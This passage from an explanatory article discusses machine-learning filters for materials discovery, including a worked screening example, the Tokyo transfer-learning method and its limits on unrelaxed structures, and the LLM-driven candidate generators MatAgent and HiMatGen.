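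Chemists can also make some materials that lie above the hull. Diamond is about 0.02 eV per atom less stable than graphite under ordinary conditions, but it does not turn into graphite on any human timescale. A sensible filter therefore also keeps candidates slightly above the hull.

### A made-up screen

In this example, which is not from the study, 100 of 10,000 candidates lie exactly on the hull and the other 9,900 lie 0.3 eV per atom above it. A model predicts each candidate's energy above the hull, with errors that follow a bell curve centred on zero. The researcher runs DFT on every candidate whose predicted energy is at or below a chosen cutoff.

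| Spread of errors (eV per atom) | Stable, cutoff 0 | Unstable, cutoff 0 | Stable, cutoff 0.1 | Unstable, cutoff 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 13 | 84 | 225 |
| 0.15 | 50 | 225 | 75 | 903 |
| 0.30 | 50 | 1,571 | 63 | 2,500 |

With a cutoff of zero, the filter rejects half of the stable candidates whatever the spread of the errors, because half of the errors are positive. At a spread of 0.15, the researcher would run 275 DFT calculations and find 50 stable materials, a success rate of 18%. Finding 50 by choosing candidates at random would take about 5,000 calculations. So a model with an error of 0.15 can be very useful as a filter, though most of the candidates it selects are unstable.

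At a spread of 0.05, almost no unstable candidates pass, so the researcher can raise the cutoff to 0.1 and find nearly all the stable ones with very few extra unstable ones. At a spread of 0.15, the same change adds 25 stable materials but also 678 unstable ones.

The Tokyo method's RMSE was about 0.05 on familiar layered compounds, 0.10 on new hosts and 0.15 on alloys within the training range. If the energies of competing phases come from DFT, errors in energy above the hull are the same size, so these figures correspond roughly to the top three rows of the table.

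Real searches are harder than this example. Many candidates lie only slightly above the hull. With an error spread of 0.15, a candidate at 0.05 would pass a cutoff of zero 37% of the time, compared with 50% for a stable one. Errors on similar materials also tend to go in the same direction, so a whole family of poor candidates could pass, or a family of good ones could fail.

### Does the method need a finished calculation first?

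A DFT program usually "relaxes" a crystal, moving its atoms and adjusting its unit cell until the forces are nearly zero. Kawaguchi and colleagues relaxed all 9,024 layered compounds, and the Materials Project also supplies relaxed structures. Sugiura and Mizoguchi don't say whether they used the relaxed structures, but the databases provide those.

Using relaxed structures as inputs is a problem for a real search, because the calculation that relaxes a crystal also gives its energy. For a new candidate, a researcher has only a guess at the structure, usually copied from a similar material.

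A structure guessed by swapping one element for another in a known compound can be close or far off. In graphite, the measured distance between carbon sheets is 5.35 ångströms with potassium between them and 5.65 with rubidium, so a researcher who replaced potassium with rubidium without moving the sheets would be wrong by only 0.30 ångströms. The distance is 3.67 ångströms with lithium and 5.29 with barium, so a barium compound copied from the lithium one would start with its sheets 1.62 ångströms too close together.

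The pretrained networks calculate their features from the distances between atoms, so an unrelaxed guess at a crystal's structure gets a different vector from the relaxed crystal. If the regression model was trained only on relaxed structures, it may predict the wrong value from that vector. The preprint includes no test on unrelaxed structures, so it is unknown how much of its accuracy the method would keep.

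Even a moderate loss of accuracy would matter. If the method's errors have a spread of 0.10 eV per atom and the unrelaxed structures add an independent error of the same size, the combined spread is √(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.14 eV per atom. In the made-up screen with a cutoff of zero, the number of unstable candidates that pass would rise from 13 to about 170.

The layered compounds would allow a test without any new DFT calculations. For each host, a researcher could take one relaxed compound, replace its inserted atom with each of the other 47 elements without moving any atoms, and predict the known energies of the relaxed versions from these unrelaxed structures. Training on such structures might also help. Sugiura and Mizoguchi cite a paper by Gibson, Hire and Hennig on a related approach that adds training examples to teach a GNN to predict relaxed energies from unrelaxed structures.

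A universal interatomic potential could relax the guessed structure quickly, but it would also predict the formation energy, so the Tokyo method would add little for that property.

### Properties that cost more to calculate

The method could save more work on properties that take much longer to calculate than a relaxation. A researcher could relax every candidate to produce the inputs the method needs, calculate the property for some candidates, and use the method to predict it for the rest.

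An accurate band gap is one such property. For lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material, Kawaguchi and colleagues got a band gap of 1.16 eV from their DFT settings, while a more accurate method called GW gives about 3 eV. They avoided GW because it would have taken too much computing for thousands of compounds. A group could run GW on a few hundred compounds and train the regression model on the results. It could first test the Tokyo method on the DFT band gaps that the database already lists for 9,004 of the compounds.

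Data are also scarce for lattice thermal conductivity, which measures how well vibrations carry heat through a crystal. Klochko and d'Aquin (2026) report in *Two-stage transfer learning for deep learning-based prediction of lattice thermal conductivity* that datasets of precise calculated values cover only a few dozen materials, with little variety among them. They study whether transfer learning can make a deep learning model more accurate and robust with so little data. The Tokyo method might help too, but its smallest published test used 2,261 training alloys, so its performance with a few dozen examples is unknown.

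Sugiura and Mizoguchi list band gaps, mechanical stiffness and quantities used to choose catalysts as properties still to test. They expect ion movement and defects, which both matter in batteries, to be harder.

The average voltage of a battery electrode is easier to predict, because it can be calculated from energies. Against lithium metal, the voltage in volts equals the intercalation energy per lithium atom in eV, with the sign reversed. But small errors per atom add up. Lithium cobalt oxide (LiCoO₂) has four atoms for each lithium, including the lithium itself, so an error of 0.1 eV per atom in its formation energy changes the predicted voltage by 0.4 volts. The lithium–graphite compound LiC₆ has seven, so the same error changes the voltage by 0.7 volts.

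### Computing, code and data

Simple models need much less computing than a large network. Li and colleagues report that ALIGNN took 28 hours on graphics processors and 224 hours on ordinary processors to train on the 2018 database, while their simpler models took about a minute on features they had already calculated.

Sugiura and Mizoguchi don't report running times, but their method is closer to the simpler models. Choosing the settings takes only 80 fits of a regression model, which they ran with a standard software library. For a new property, most of the work would be calculating or measuring the training values.

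The pretrained networks are public, and the researchers offer their code and the two datasets on reasonable request. Much of the data is also available elsewhere. Kawaguchi and colleagues have posted the formation energies, Fermi energies and calculation files for the layered compounds on the repository figshare, and the alloys come from the Materials Project. An outside group could therefore rebuild the tests, but would need the code or the researchers' help to match details missing from the preprint, such as the kernel width.

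### MatAgent as a source of candidates

The same laboratory's MatAgent could supply the candidates. Takahara, Mizoguchi and Liu (2025), in *Accelerated Inorganic Materials Design with Generative AI Agents*, built it around a general-purpose language model. The user sets a target formation energy, and the system repeats four steps:

1. The language model chooses one of four aids: its latest proposals, its best earlier proposals, a list of chemically related elements, or a database of explanations of how changing a material's composition affects its properties.
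2. It proposes a chemical formula and gives a reason.
3. A diffusion model generates up to 20 possible crystal structures for that formula.
4. A GNN predicts the formation energy of each structure, and the lowest value goes back to the language model as feedback.

Takahara and colleagues ran 20 searches of 15 rounds each, using two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Without the aids, o3-mini often succeeded at the hardest target, −3.8 eV per atom, but about 60% of its best candidates were hafnium dioxide, a well-known compound, and none were new to the reference dataset. With the aids, 55% of its best candidates were chemically plausible, distinct from each other and new. For GPT-4o, the aids raised this share from 20% to 60%.

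Users can also add conditions in ordinary language. When the researchers asked for compounds made only of non-metals, the share that met the condition rose from zero to 83%. A chemist would still have to check the rest.

A search counted as successful if the GNN predicted an energy within 0.25 eV per atom of the target. The researchers did not relax the structures first, so the success rates depend on how accurately the GNN predicts the energies of unrelaxed structures. They had trained it on structures from a set of 48,323, all within 0.02 eV per atom of the hull. The training data included almost no unstable crystals, so the GNN might predict energies that are too low for them, as ALIGNN did for the distorted alloys.

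Choosing the lowest of up to 20 predictions adds to this problem, because it favours structures whose energies the GNN has underestimated. If 20 structures had the same true energy and the prediction errors were independent with a spread of 0.10 eV per atom, the lowest prediction would be 0.19 eV per atom too low on average.

Decoupled transfer learning could replace the GNN in step 4, though neither study tests this combination. It would be most useful for target energies beyond those in the training data; even the −3.8 target lay within the range of MatAgent's dataset. The training data would need to include unstable and unrelaxed structures, and a search for stable materials should use the energy above the hull as feedback instead of the formation energy. According to the University of Tokyo, the MatAgent researchers are working on balancing several properties at once and accounting for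 how easy a material is to make.

Newer systems can propose more candidates. *Scaling LLM Agents for Materials Design through Hierarchical Collective Reasoning* (Choi and Jung, 2026) describes HiMatGen, a hierarchy of many language-model agents. Across six sets of elements, HiMatGen produced 1.9 times as many final candidates as a single agent running on GPT-6 Astra, and 1.7 times as many structures that were stable, distinct and new. The number of useful structures grew slightly less than the number of candidates, so many poor candidates still have to be filtered out.
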